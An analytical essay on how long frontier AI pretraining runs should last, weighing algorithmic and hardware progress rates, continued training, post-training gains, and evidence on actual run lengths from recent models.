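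Developers planned most of these changes in advance, so they are not examples of developers adopting a method invented mid-run. They do indicate when developers could introduce one. New data, a better learning-rate schedule or a form of attention that needs less compute could probably replace the planned one at the same point, but nothing in either report suggests that a developer could easily change a model's size partway through pretraining.

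Adding something late can also be worse than including it from the start. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this for images in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its report on the model of the same name. It trained several versions of a model on the same total amounts of text and images. In one version, images made up 10% of the data from the beginning. In another, the first 80% of training used only text, and the rest used an even mixture of the two. The late version scored lower on all six groups of tests, including visual reasoning (39.0 against 43.8) and knowledge from text (43.1 against 45.5). These differences are modest, and timing may not explain all of the gap, because the late version also had a much higher proportion of images once they were added.

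### Continuing from a finished model

Between late 2025 and early 2026, several developers upgraded existing models by training them further. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how sparse attention was added to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which had used dense attention. DeepSeek first trained only the new component that selects tokens, on 2.1 billion tokens. It then trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens, about 3% of the number it later used to pretrain the smaller V4 model.

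The upgrade made long texts much cheaper to process but did not make the model more capable. DeepSeek found that the two versions performed about equally on standard tests. The wait calculation counts only the finished model's performance, so this kind of improvement would hardly affect it. The upgrade still has economic value, and it can make later training stages cheaper if they involve long texts.

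*GLM-5* (2026) reports the same kind of upgrade with much less training. Its developers added DeepSeek's sparse attention to their own model after most of its training, using 20 billion tokens, about 2% of what DeepSeek used. They regard this as enough to match the original model, and contrast it with the "astronomical" cost of training from scratch. The new version scored up to 6.3 points higher on two of four long-text tests and 3.3 points lower on another, and both versions scored 100% on the fourth. After identical further training, the two versions performed equally well.

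Kimi K2.5 is a much larger example. Moonshot AI took a checkpoint from near the end of the training of Kimi K2, an earlier text model, and trained it on about 15 trillion further tokens of text and images, with a larger share of code. Kimi K2 had itself learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so the second stage was roughly as long as the first, measured in data. (Although the developers recommend mixing in images from the start, their own model began with the equivalent of a full pretraining run on text.)

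*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how another company, the software maker Cursor, continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, mostly on code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. In an experiment on a smaller model, Cursor found that more of this further pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning.

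In this case, the parameters also moved between generations of chips. According to the technical report quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes on *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI trained on Nvidia H800 chips, from the same generation as the H100. Cursor used the newer B300 chips and an 8-bit number format. The move took place between training stages, so it doesn't show how easily a developer can replace chips during a pretraining run. New chips often have more memory or work best with different number formats, and a model's ideal size and structure depend on both. An older model may therefore use new chips less efficiently than a model designed for them.

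Continuing from an existing model does not by itself change the best length of the next stage. If the inherited training keeps its value, it contributes the same amount whenever the next stage begins, so it does not affect which starting date is best. At the 2025 rates, the next stage should still last about 8.6 months at most. Training in stages does let a developer use the chips and methods available at the start of each stage, while a single long run would have to keep those it started with.

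### Gains from post-training

Developers can often improve a finished model with little extra training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveys techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and generating many answers and choosing the best. It estimates each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Adapting the model to a technique typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

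One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests of facts and mathematics, it did better than GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that took about 20 times as much compute to train. Training Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its pretraining.

These numbers overstate the general benefit, because many of the techniques help with only a few tasks, while more pretraining helps with a wide range. A method for teaching models to follow instructions had an estimated gain of more than 3,900 on that task but no gain on many language tests. Some techniques also make the model far more expensive to use. Generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and choosing the best one had a gain of more than 26, but multiplied the cost of each answer by about 200. Davidson and colleagues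 took their data from other researchers' experiments, which often gave only a lower limit, and have little confidence in any single estimate.

Since 2023, post-training has become a much larger part of development. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining, mostly to expand reinforcement learning, and found that performance kept improving as it spent more. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a developer of the small open model OLMoE Instruct reports that the team raised the model's average score on a set of tests from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of pretraining unchanged.

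There is also some evidence from the industry as a whole. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Among other models, the rise was only 6 points a year. Some of the newer reasoning models probably had better pretraining as well, so the whole difference should not be credited to post-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and says only that the two roughly coincide.

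If a developer can apply the latest post-training methods to any finished model, those methods multiply its performance by the same factor whatever the length of the pretraining run. How fast they improve therefore doesn't affect how long the run should last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements triple efficiency each year, on top of progress in pretraining. A developer who mistakenly treated this gain as fixed at the start of the run would calculate a best run length of 4.8 months instead of 8.6.

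However, if post-training lasts three months, pretraining must end three months before the planned release, and the developer should count back from that earlier date to decide when to start. A long reinforcement-learning stage is itself a training run. It can start with the newest chips and methods, but a developer who extends it for many months faces the same choice as in pretraining.

### What still took a new run

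*DeepSeek-V3.2* acknowledges that after continued training and post-training, the model still had less general knowledge than the leading commercial models because its total training compute was smaller. DeepSeek planned to close that gap with more pretraining.

DeepSeek trained its V4 models in new pretraining runs, using 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. For these runs it changed the optimiser and the attention design, widened the connections between layers, and used a larger and more carefully selected collection of text. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, before post-training, the smaller model did better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on most tests while using fewer parameters for each token. Both the data and the design contributed to the improvement, but the paper does not separate their effects.

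Some of these changes may not have required a new run. DeepSeek had already added sparse attention to an existing model, and developers can introduce better data at any time. The model's size and the connections between its layers are the most likely to be fixed once a run starts, because they determine which parameters exist and how they work together. It is less clear whether the optimiser is fixed, since a developer could in principle switch to a new one at a checkpoint.

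A developer may also start again because an old model is soon worth little compared with a new run. At the 2025 rates, algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year and chips multiply it by 3.6, which together give a factor of 10.8 for runs of the same length. A year-old model would then have only about 9% of the new run's effective compute, so a developer who discards it loses little and can change everything. Moonshot AI had more to lose with Kimi K2.5, because about half of the model's training data came from the earlier run. Starting again would have roughly doubled the cost of training it.

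## Which rate of algorithmic progress belongs in the formula

The 8.6-month limit assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Other estimates range from about 1.3 to 60 times a year, for which the same formula gives best run lengths from 21 months down to less than three months. Some of this spread is measurement error, because researchers have few models to compare and often guess how much compute went into them. But much of it comes from the estimates measuring different things.

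A developer who starts a large run a year later can use the algorithms that researchers invent in the meantime. The formula needs the factor by which those algorithms reduce the compute needed at the size of the planned run. This rate should leave out improvements that the developer could still add after starting, since they are no reason to wait. It should also leave out methods for imitating a stronger model, since a developer at the frontier usually has no stronger model to imitate. Nobody has measured exactly this rate, so a developer has to take the nearest estimates and correct for the differences.

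### Reaching an old result with less compute

The 2022 article on run lengths took its rate from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, the best of them needed 44 times less, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as much compute for each pass.

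This method is simple, but its result depends on the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that early networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. With a hard target, almost all of the improvement seems to come from algorithms. The rate also varies by task. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years for machine translation, or nearly 4x a year, compared with 1.7x a year for images.

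They also thought that their method underestimated progress, because it measures gains only after some system has achieved the result. Before AlexNet, matching its accuracy with older methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute, and the 44-fold figure excludes this gain. They argued that a new capability might represent a further 100-fold gain or more. The omission matters for a frontier developer, who wants results that no system has achieved yet.

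Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, replaced the single target with a statistical model. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. A model's prediction error falls as it gets more parameters (N) and more training data (D). Their preferred equation is

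error = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β,

where N_eff and D_eff are the effective numbers of parameters and tokens. Both grow exponentially with the publication date, even if N and D stay the same. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of N_eff and D_eff add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

The fit implies that the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. These figures round to the factor of 3 and the range of 2 to 6 that Epoch AI used in its 2025 estimate of the longest run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

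The main weakness of this approach is that developers introduced better methods while also increasing their budgets, so the data can't cleanly separate the two effects. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's first author, discusses this assumption in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He reports Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting it could make growth as much as nine times slower, and calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the confidence interval widened to 1.5x to 64x a year. The best run length would then range from under three months to 17 months.

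### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind these rates. They removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components saved less than a factor of two, and all of them together saved less than a factor of ten, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that the statistical model implies for the whole period.

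They traced most of the missing gain to the Transformer, the network design that replaced the older LSTM after 2017. Its advantage grows with the size of the run. In their small experiments, the Transformer was 8 to 29 times as efficient as the LSTM, depending on the target. Extrapolating to larger runs gives a factor of 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted in 2022, adds another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted adds a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year.

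Suppose a developer has used Transformers since 2017 and trains larger ones each year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM keeps rising as the models grow, even though its algorithm stays the same. Waiting would not give the developer a new algorithm, so it should not count this gain as a reason to shorten the training run.

If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is proportional to C^a for a run of C operations, the run is worth as much as an LSTM run of C^(1+a) operations, apart from a constant factor. The starting date that gives the largest C also gives the largest C^(1+a), so the exponent a does not affect how long the developer should wait. The developer should measure progress against the best algorithm it could use today. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks,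 grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. If algorithmic progress were zero, only hardware would improve and the longest sensible run would be 3.3 years.

The same results give a less extreme rate, roughly 1.5x a year, if the other improvements all came after the Transformer. For a run of 2023 size, the full 352-fold gain became available when the Transformer appeared. The other improvements would then have added a factor of 3.7 × 2.6 = 9.6 in about six years. At that rate, the best run length is 18 months.

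In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction to model size, improvements to the learning algorithm have made training at most about ten times more efficient since 2018. That is about 1.3x a year, which gives a best run length of 21 months. His estimate isn't independent, because he relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues. He also says he has no experience of training language models.

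One argument favors the higher average of 2.1x. Nobody can predict when the next advance as large as the Transformer will arrive. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a developer who wants the highest expected capability should count such jumps at their average yearly contribution to that logarithm. But this average is unreliable because it rests on one very large jump in eleven years.

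The evidence for scale-dependent gains is also limited. The largest LSTM runs in the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results to 2023 means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested a related idea on newer models, that extra compute had become more valuable since late 2022. The estimated changes were all positive, but none was statistically significant. This is compatible with a large change in 2017 and little change since, but the test was so imprecise that it could easily have missed a moderate change.

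*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that most gains have favoured large runs and suggests that growing budgets may be the reason. Researchers who expect more compute every year have good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might find more methods for small runs. For a developer at the frontier, the large-scale rate is still the relevant one, as long as it includes only new methods.

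### Frontier progress and catching up

More recent studies replace prediction error with scores on many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation includes several sizes trained in the same way, so differences within it should come from compute alone. The average was k = 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives a growth rate of 1.77, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

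This estimate is closer to what a frontier developer needs, because it follows the most capable models and excludes distilled ones, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. But it is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama generations give 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but have no strong reason to drop it. Across the three generations, the plausible range runs from 1x to 50x a year. When they follow the models with the best algorithms for their size instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rises to 9x.

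*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher rate. This post from the technical governance team at MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. For each of several levels on an index of ten tests, the author found the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most was about 60x.

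These lines often rest on a handful of models released within a few months. At one capability level, the fitted rate was almost 30,000x a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which works out to 5¹², or more than 200 million x a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high result. The author repeated the analysis without them and got 44x and 16x. The reader accepted the correction but still thought the rates too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks.

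Even if these rates are right, they mostly describe how fast developers can catch up to an existing model, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Once a strong model exists, other developers can use its outputs as training data, and they know that its level of performance is possible. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Someone has to train the teacher first, so a developer can't get this saving on a model beyond the frontier.

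A developer trying to match a rival should use the faster rate. Suppose matching the rival's model would take a year with current chips and methods. If algorithms improve 16x a year and hardware improves 1.35x, the developer should wait 4.4 months and then train for 3.9 months, finishing after 8.3 months instead of 12. A large laboratory that wants a cheaper version of its own best model should also use the faster rate.

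Frontier progress could in principle be the faster of the two. MIRI's post notes that extra compute may bring rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, in which case a small improvement in algorithms could be worth a very large amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown make a similar argument about new capabilities. This possibility is a reason not to treat 3x as a maximum, but it does not justify using 16x or 60x, which come from a different measurement.

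Catching up has also been slower over longer periods. By early 2026, Karpathy's nanochat project could match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this roughly 600-fold fall over seven years might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from making better use of the chips, and 8 from better data. If this guess is right, everything except hardware improved by only 1.9x a year.

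### Data, post-training and prices

Better data may account for much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. Developers now filter web text heavily, generate synthetic examples and pay experts to write new material. Ho's 2024 study could not distinguish better data from better use of the same data, and in his 2026 essay he argues that data may explain most of the gain. A frontier developer should count these improvements in its rate of progress as long as they don't depend on copying a stronger model. But developers can often add new data mid-run, so only part of this gain is a reason to delay the start.

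Developers can apply most post-training gains to a finished model, so these gains belong outside the formula. The newer estimates include some of them, because benchmark scores reflect both pretraining and post-training. Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and it deliberately includes post-training. Dividing it by 3, Anthropic's informal estimate of the yearly gain from post-training, leaves 3.3x for everything else and a best run length of 8.0 months. Both numbers are guesses, but the calculation shows how progress could be 10x a year with post-training and about 3x without it. Dividing the 6x estimate by 3 would leave 2x, but that probably removes too much, because the 6x estimate captures only part of the progress in post-training.

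The price of using a model also falls quickly, but this is a different quantity. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After restricting the data to open models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about 3x a year to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure from the same research for a test of graduate-level science questions, 3.22x a year with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54x to 6.75x.

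The 3x fall in prices may match the 3x rate for training only by coincidence. A developer can lower the price of each answer by training a smaller model for longer, which may raise the cost of training. Byrnes thinks that distillation explains most of the fall in prices. He argues that the 8-month halving time, the 3x fall in prices, and a guess of 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, are similar numbers that describe three different things.

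Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some hardware gains as algorithmic ones. When a new chip supports a less precise number format, for instance, engineers have to adapt their training methods to use it. If this cuts the cost of training by a factor of 1.3, an analyst might credit the gain to algorithms and then count it again in the chip's price-performance. Double counting matters particularly for the wait calculation because the formula adds the two growth rates. With algorithmic progress of 4x a year, the best run length is 7.1 months. Removing a yearly double count of 1.3x would lengthen it to 8.4 months.

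### The limit at each rate

The table gives the best run length for each rate of algorithmic progress if hardware improves by 1.35x a year. The 8.6 months at 3x is a published estimate, and the other lengths are calculated from the formula L = 1/(g_H + g_S).

| Algorithmic progress per year | Where the rate comes from | Best run length | Does it apply to a frontier run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Learning algorithms since 2018, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 21.3 months | Yes, but it omits better data and any future jump |
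| 1.7x | Image recognition, in Hernandez and Brown | 14.4 months | Doubtful, because it concerns another field and an old result |
| 2.1x | Identified improvements from 2012 to 2023, in Gundlach and colleagues | 11.5 months | Partly, because most of the gain came from one jump |
| 3x | Language-model pretraining, rounded from Ho and colleagues (2024) | 8.6 months | Mostly, though it may include gains from scale |
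| 6x | The most capable models, in Ho and colleagues (2025) | 5.7 months | Partly, because it includes some post-training |
| 10x | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 4.6 months | Probably not, because it includes all post-training |
| 16x | Catching up, median rate from MIRI | 3.9 months | Probably not |
| 60x | Catching up, weighted average from MIRI | 2.7 months | Probably not |

A developer planning a frontier run should probably assume that algorithms improve by 2x to 3x a year. New learning algorithms seem to contribute 1.3x to 1.5x in a year without a major discovery, or about 2x with the Transformer averaged in. In Byrnes's division of the nanochat savings, better data adds about 1.35x a year. Multiplying these gives roughly 1.8x to 2.8x, and removing post-training from the newer estimates gives 2x to 3.3x. At 2x to 3x a year, the best run would last between 8.6 and 12.1 months, which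 puts Epoch AI's 2025 figure at the short end. This range is a judgement based on several guesses, and a developer with its own large-scale experiments could estimate the rate much better.

The strongest reason to choose a higher rate is that the data are old. The 2024 study's data end in 2023, and even the newer studies include no models from 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses 3x for algorithms, though it cites a newer estimate of 6x. If AI systems have already sped up algorithmic research, the rate for a run starting now could be higher than any average of past years.

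The choice between the middle rows makes a fairly small difference. A developer who trains for 8.6 months still gets 91% of the best possible effective compute if the true rate is 6x, and 89% if it is 1.7x. The same run gets only 66% if the rate is 16x, and 37% if it is 60x. Confusing frontier progress with catching up is therefore a more serious mistake than choosing 6x instead of 3x.

Hardware adds less uncertainty than algorithms do. Estimates of its price-performance trend, including Epoch AI's newer data on chip purchases, mostly fall between 1.3x and 1.5x a year, and *From AGI to ASI* puts the average over six decades at about 1.5x. If algorithms improve 3x a year, moving from one end of this range to the other changes the best run length by less than a month. If they improve 60x a year, it changes by less than three days. The hardware trend has a substantial effect only if algorithms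 improve slowly. If they improve 1.3x a year, the best run would last 23 months with the slower hardware trend and 18 months with the faster one.

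## Whether developers follow the calculation

The limit of 8.6 to 12 months for a frontier run assumes that the developer works towards a fixed date, expects smooth progress and buys chips for a single run. Few laboratories fit that description. The limit could still hold if other pressures push developers towards it, so both the assumptions and the lengths of real runs are worth checking.

### Working without a deadline

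For developers without a fixed date, Sevilla and colleagues expect competition to act much like a deadline. A reader of the forum copy of their article offered a precedent from biology. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and in 1998 was still scheduled to take another five years. Craig Venter then founded a company to do the job in two years with newer methods, and the two projects finished a first draft at about the same time. The example supports the claim that a later start can catch up with a very early one. It is weaker evidence about training runs that differ by a few months, where a poor choice does little harm.

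Sevilla later described the decision differently in a reply on LessWrong. As he understands it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they still see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

A calculation that is not Sevilla's suggests that the two accounts can agree. A run at constant speed that has lasted L years adds compute at the proportional rate 1/L. After three months, another month adds a third to the total, but after eight months it adds an eighth. The models that rivals could train for the same money improve at the rate g. A developer that wants its model to compare as well as possible with new rivals on release day should therefore stop when 1/L falls to g. This gives L = 1/g again, without assuming a deadline.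 At the 2025 rates, chips and algorithms together improve by about 12% a month, and a run's monthly gain falls to that level after 8.6 months. If rivals' budgets also keep growing, the developer should stop after about five months.

A developer who is losing customers should stop earlier still. OpenAI may have been in this position in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, Altman told employees that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a very strong model within a few weeks. OpenAI was also closing its video app, Sora, to free computing capacity, while Anthropic was gaining business customers. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a speculative blog post, suggests that laboratories may release a model from an unfinished pretraining run once it is better than the previous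 finished version.

### Progress in jumps

*Empirical Evidence*, the 2023 LessWrong post that tests the calculation, objects that chip makers release new chips only every one to two years. Most training runs are much shorter than that, so a developer who starts later and keeps the same deadline will usually get the same chips. If releases are 18 months apart, a new chip would come out during only one in six three-month runs, but during nearly half of 8.6-month runs.

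Jumps in hardware may move the upper limit on training time by only a few months, but the objection still applies to ordinary runs, whose developers mostly aren't choosing between a longer run and a better chip.

Another reader of Sevilla and colleagues' forum copy argued that jumps in hardware and algorithms tend to reinforce each other. A developer who abandons an old model because it is poorly suited to new chips will also adopt every algorithmic improvement since the last run. If hardware or algorithms stagnate, the developer should keep the old model until the accumulated gains justify paying for a new run. New runs would then cluster around major releases and discoveries instead of being spread evenly over time.

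Progress in pretraining has been uneven too, at least at OpenAI. The company published the log-perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and that scores improved greatly from GPT-5.3 onwards. A developer who planned from the earlier scores alone would have expected to gain little by waiting. But the scores measure the quality of finished models, not the compute needed to reach it, so OpenAI may have made training much more efficient in those years without improving the score. OpenAI also had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact.

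Sevilla and colleagues argued that uncertainty is a reason not to plan a long run. *Empirical Evidence* reports that people from EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said surprises can also make runs longer. They claimed that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware midway, and that researchers may extend a run to adopt an unexpected new method. The claim about GPT-4 is second-hand, but both kinds of extension are plausible, since a developer who has spent months on a model may prefer to prolong its training rather than discard it.

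### Chips that outlast the run

The basic model charges the full price of the chips to one run, but large clusters remain useful for years. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips and trained Grok 3 there. In May 2026, Krietzberg (2026) reported in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, was leasing the entire capacity of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a rival frontier developer. The data centre had opened nearly two years earlier.

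Being able to resell chips favours shorter runs. Suppose, for illustration, that chips lose 30% of their value each year and the developer can sell them after training. They then lose about 23% of their purchase price over an 8.6-month run and 12% over a run half as long. For the same net cost, the shorter run can use 1.9 times as many chips, which gives it nearly as much compute. It also starts 4.3 months later, with better chips and algorithms. At the 2025 rates, it ends with about 55% more effective compute than the longer run. However, the developer would have to finance and connect a cluster almost twice as large, which puts a practical limit on how short the run can be.

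Renting has a similar effect, but how much this matters at the frontier depends on the scale. In a newsletter on the time it takes to obtain computing power, Epoch AI estimated the delays at different levels of investment:

| Compute investment | How a laboratory obtains it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
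| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |

Ownership is common at the larger scales but not universal. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 20,000 of its own chips, while OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips in a Microsoft cluster. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is also a form of renting. But a laboratory that leases a whole data centre has a fixed number of chips for a long period, and can't trade a year on those chips for a few days on a hundred times as many. When the laboratory decides how long a run should last, such a lease is therefore more like ownership than like renting cloud computing by the hour.

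These delays also conflict with the idea that a developer buys the latest chips on the day a run starts. A constant delay does not change the formula, because even if chips are always a year old on arrival, a developer that starts later still gets chips that are better by the usual yearly factor. But the delay does mean that the developer has to order a data centre long before it knows which algorithms it will use. Once the chips have arrived, leaving them idle while waiting for a better method is expensive, so the delivery date probably determines when many large runs begin.

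### The 2023 test

*Empirical Evidence* compares the calculation with real runs, using a list of 746 training runs combined from several Epoch AI datasets. Most of the analysis uses only 95 of them, mainly because the other entries don't include the length of the run. The paper then adds chip prices and recalculates each run's compute from its duration and the rated speed of its hardware, assuming that training achieves 30% of that speed.

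The longest run took place in 2019 and lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. It exceeds only the shortest of the post's limits, which is 5.4 months and accounts for hardware, algorithms and budgets together. Exceeding that limit matters little, because by the model's formula a six-month run would still achieve more than 99% of the effective compute of a 5.4-month run.

The data gave much less support to the reasoning behind the limits. Developers who delay a run to get better chips should be using recent ones, but on average the chips had come out 2.54 years before the run. By the post's estimate, this roughly halved the computing speed each dollar bought. The chips used in large runs were similarly old, with an average age of 2.53 years for runs of more than 100 hours and 3 years for runs of more than 10²⁰ FLOP.

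If developers traded time against hardware quality, longer runs in a given year should have used worse chips than shorter ones. The author found no such relationship in the full dataset or in any single year except 2016, which had only four runs.

The post adds that longer runs obtained far more compute per dollar, and infers that developers could have gained by training for longer. This result is weaker than it looks because the lengths of the runs varied by several orders of magnitude, so longer runs almost inevitably got more compute from each dollar spent on chips, as the author recognises. The wait calculation also predicts that compute per dollar rises with length for any run well below the limit. The finding is evidence that developers weren't aiming for the limit, but it does not contradict the limit itself.

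Part of the chips' average age comes from the gap between generations. If a new generation appears every two years, a developer who always uses the newest one will still train on chips that are about a year old on average. Much of the remaining year and a half may come from developers using chips they already had. This can be sensible, since a chip a developer already owns costs little more than electricity unless someone else wants to use it. The basic model leaves out this case because it assumes that every run begins with a purchase.

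The author also emailed many AI researchers to ask how they chose the lengths of their runs. Many did not reply, and many who did said they could not reveal the information. The people from EleutherAI said that they and other researchers do not generally try to maximise compute per dollar, and do not think much about delaying a run to get better hardware, because progress is too hard to predict.

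The post's author is more than 95% confident that the model does not describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that it will not describe their future choices. The author finds most of the limits plausible but notes that many other models would fit the same data, and instead suggests a soft limit of about six months for runs before 2030, taken from the longest run in the dataset. Extrapolating from each year's longest run gives 6.6 months in 2030, though the trend is very noisy.

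This seems a fair conclusion about how developers behave, but the limits themselves have not been rigorously tested. No run in the dataset came near 10 months, so the data do not show whether a developer who trained for 15 or 20 months would have fallen behind.

### The trend towards longer runs

Two years later, runs seemed to be approaching the limit. In their 2025 update for Epoch AI, Emberson and Edelman examined 38 language models released after 2020 that had estimates of training time and were among the five largest by training compute when released. Training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling about every two years.

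At that rate, the longest runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. Because both the trend and the limit are uncertain, Emberson and Edelman randomly sampled many possible values of each and calculated when each sampled trend would reach its paired limit. The middle 90% of the resulting dates ran from August 2025 to September 2029, so May 2027 is a rough estimate.

Sevilla gave a later date in a reply on LessWrong. He wrote that training times for notable models had grown by about 30% a year over the previous decade, and that recent large runs often took up to 90 days, as Llama 3's did. If that growth continued, runs would last about nine months by the end of the decade.

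If run lengths grow 1.4x a year and reach 8.6 months in May 2027, frontier runs should have lasted just over three months in mid-2024, about five months in September 2025 and about seven months in October 2026. Llama 3 fits the mid-2024 figure well, but the later figures look too high. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, describes tentative evidence that run lengths could level off, and cites recent reports that frontier training had stabilised at around two months.

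### Run lengths disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Few developers publish the length of their runs in detail. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models or groups of models against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Only two entries met the criterion for development duration, and only two met the criterion for final-run compute. Some developers reported chip-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail to meet these strict criteria. Disclosure is not clearly improving. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the total score fell in 11 and rose in six.

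Three recent open models do have published run lengths:

| Model | Pretraining | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, December 2025 | About 47 days | Up to 1,024 H100s |
| Trinity Large, 2026 | 33 days | 2,048 B300s |
| EngGPT2, March 2026 | About 23 days | Up to 512 A100s |

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the most complete account. The whole process took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the reasoning model, including nine days of post-training. Its developers added chips mid-run, using 512 for the first nine and a half days of pretraining and 1,024 for the next 35. The final reinforcement-learning runs took about five days, including at least one lost to unstable hardware. The 56 days cover only the time needed to apply a finished method, not any time for major changes or new research ideas.

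The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that training Trinity Large cost Arcee AI about $20 million, roughly half of the venture capital it had raised. A company in that position has a strong reason to finish quickly and start selling. Arcee also used Nvidia's newest generation of chips, as the wait calculation recommends. *EngGPT2* (2026) instead describes training on older A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. After pretraining, EngGPT2 went through about 18 more days of long-text training, further training and post-training, so the whole process took around 41 days if the stages followed one another.

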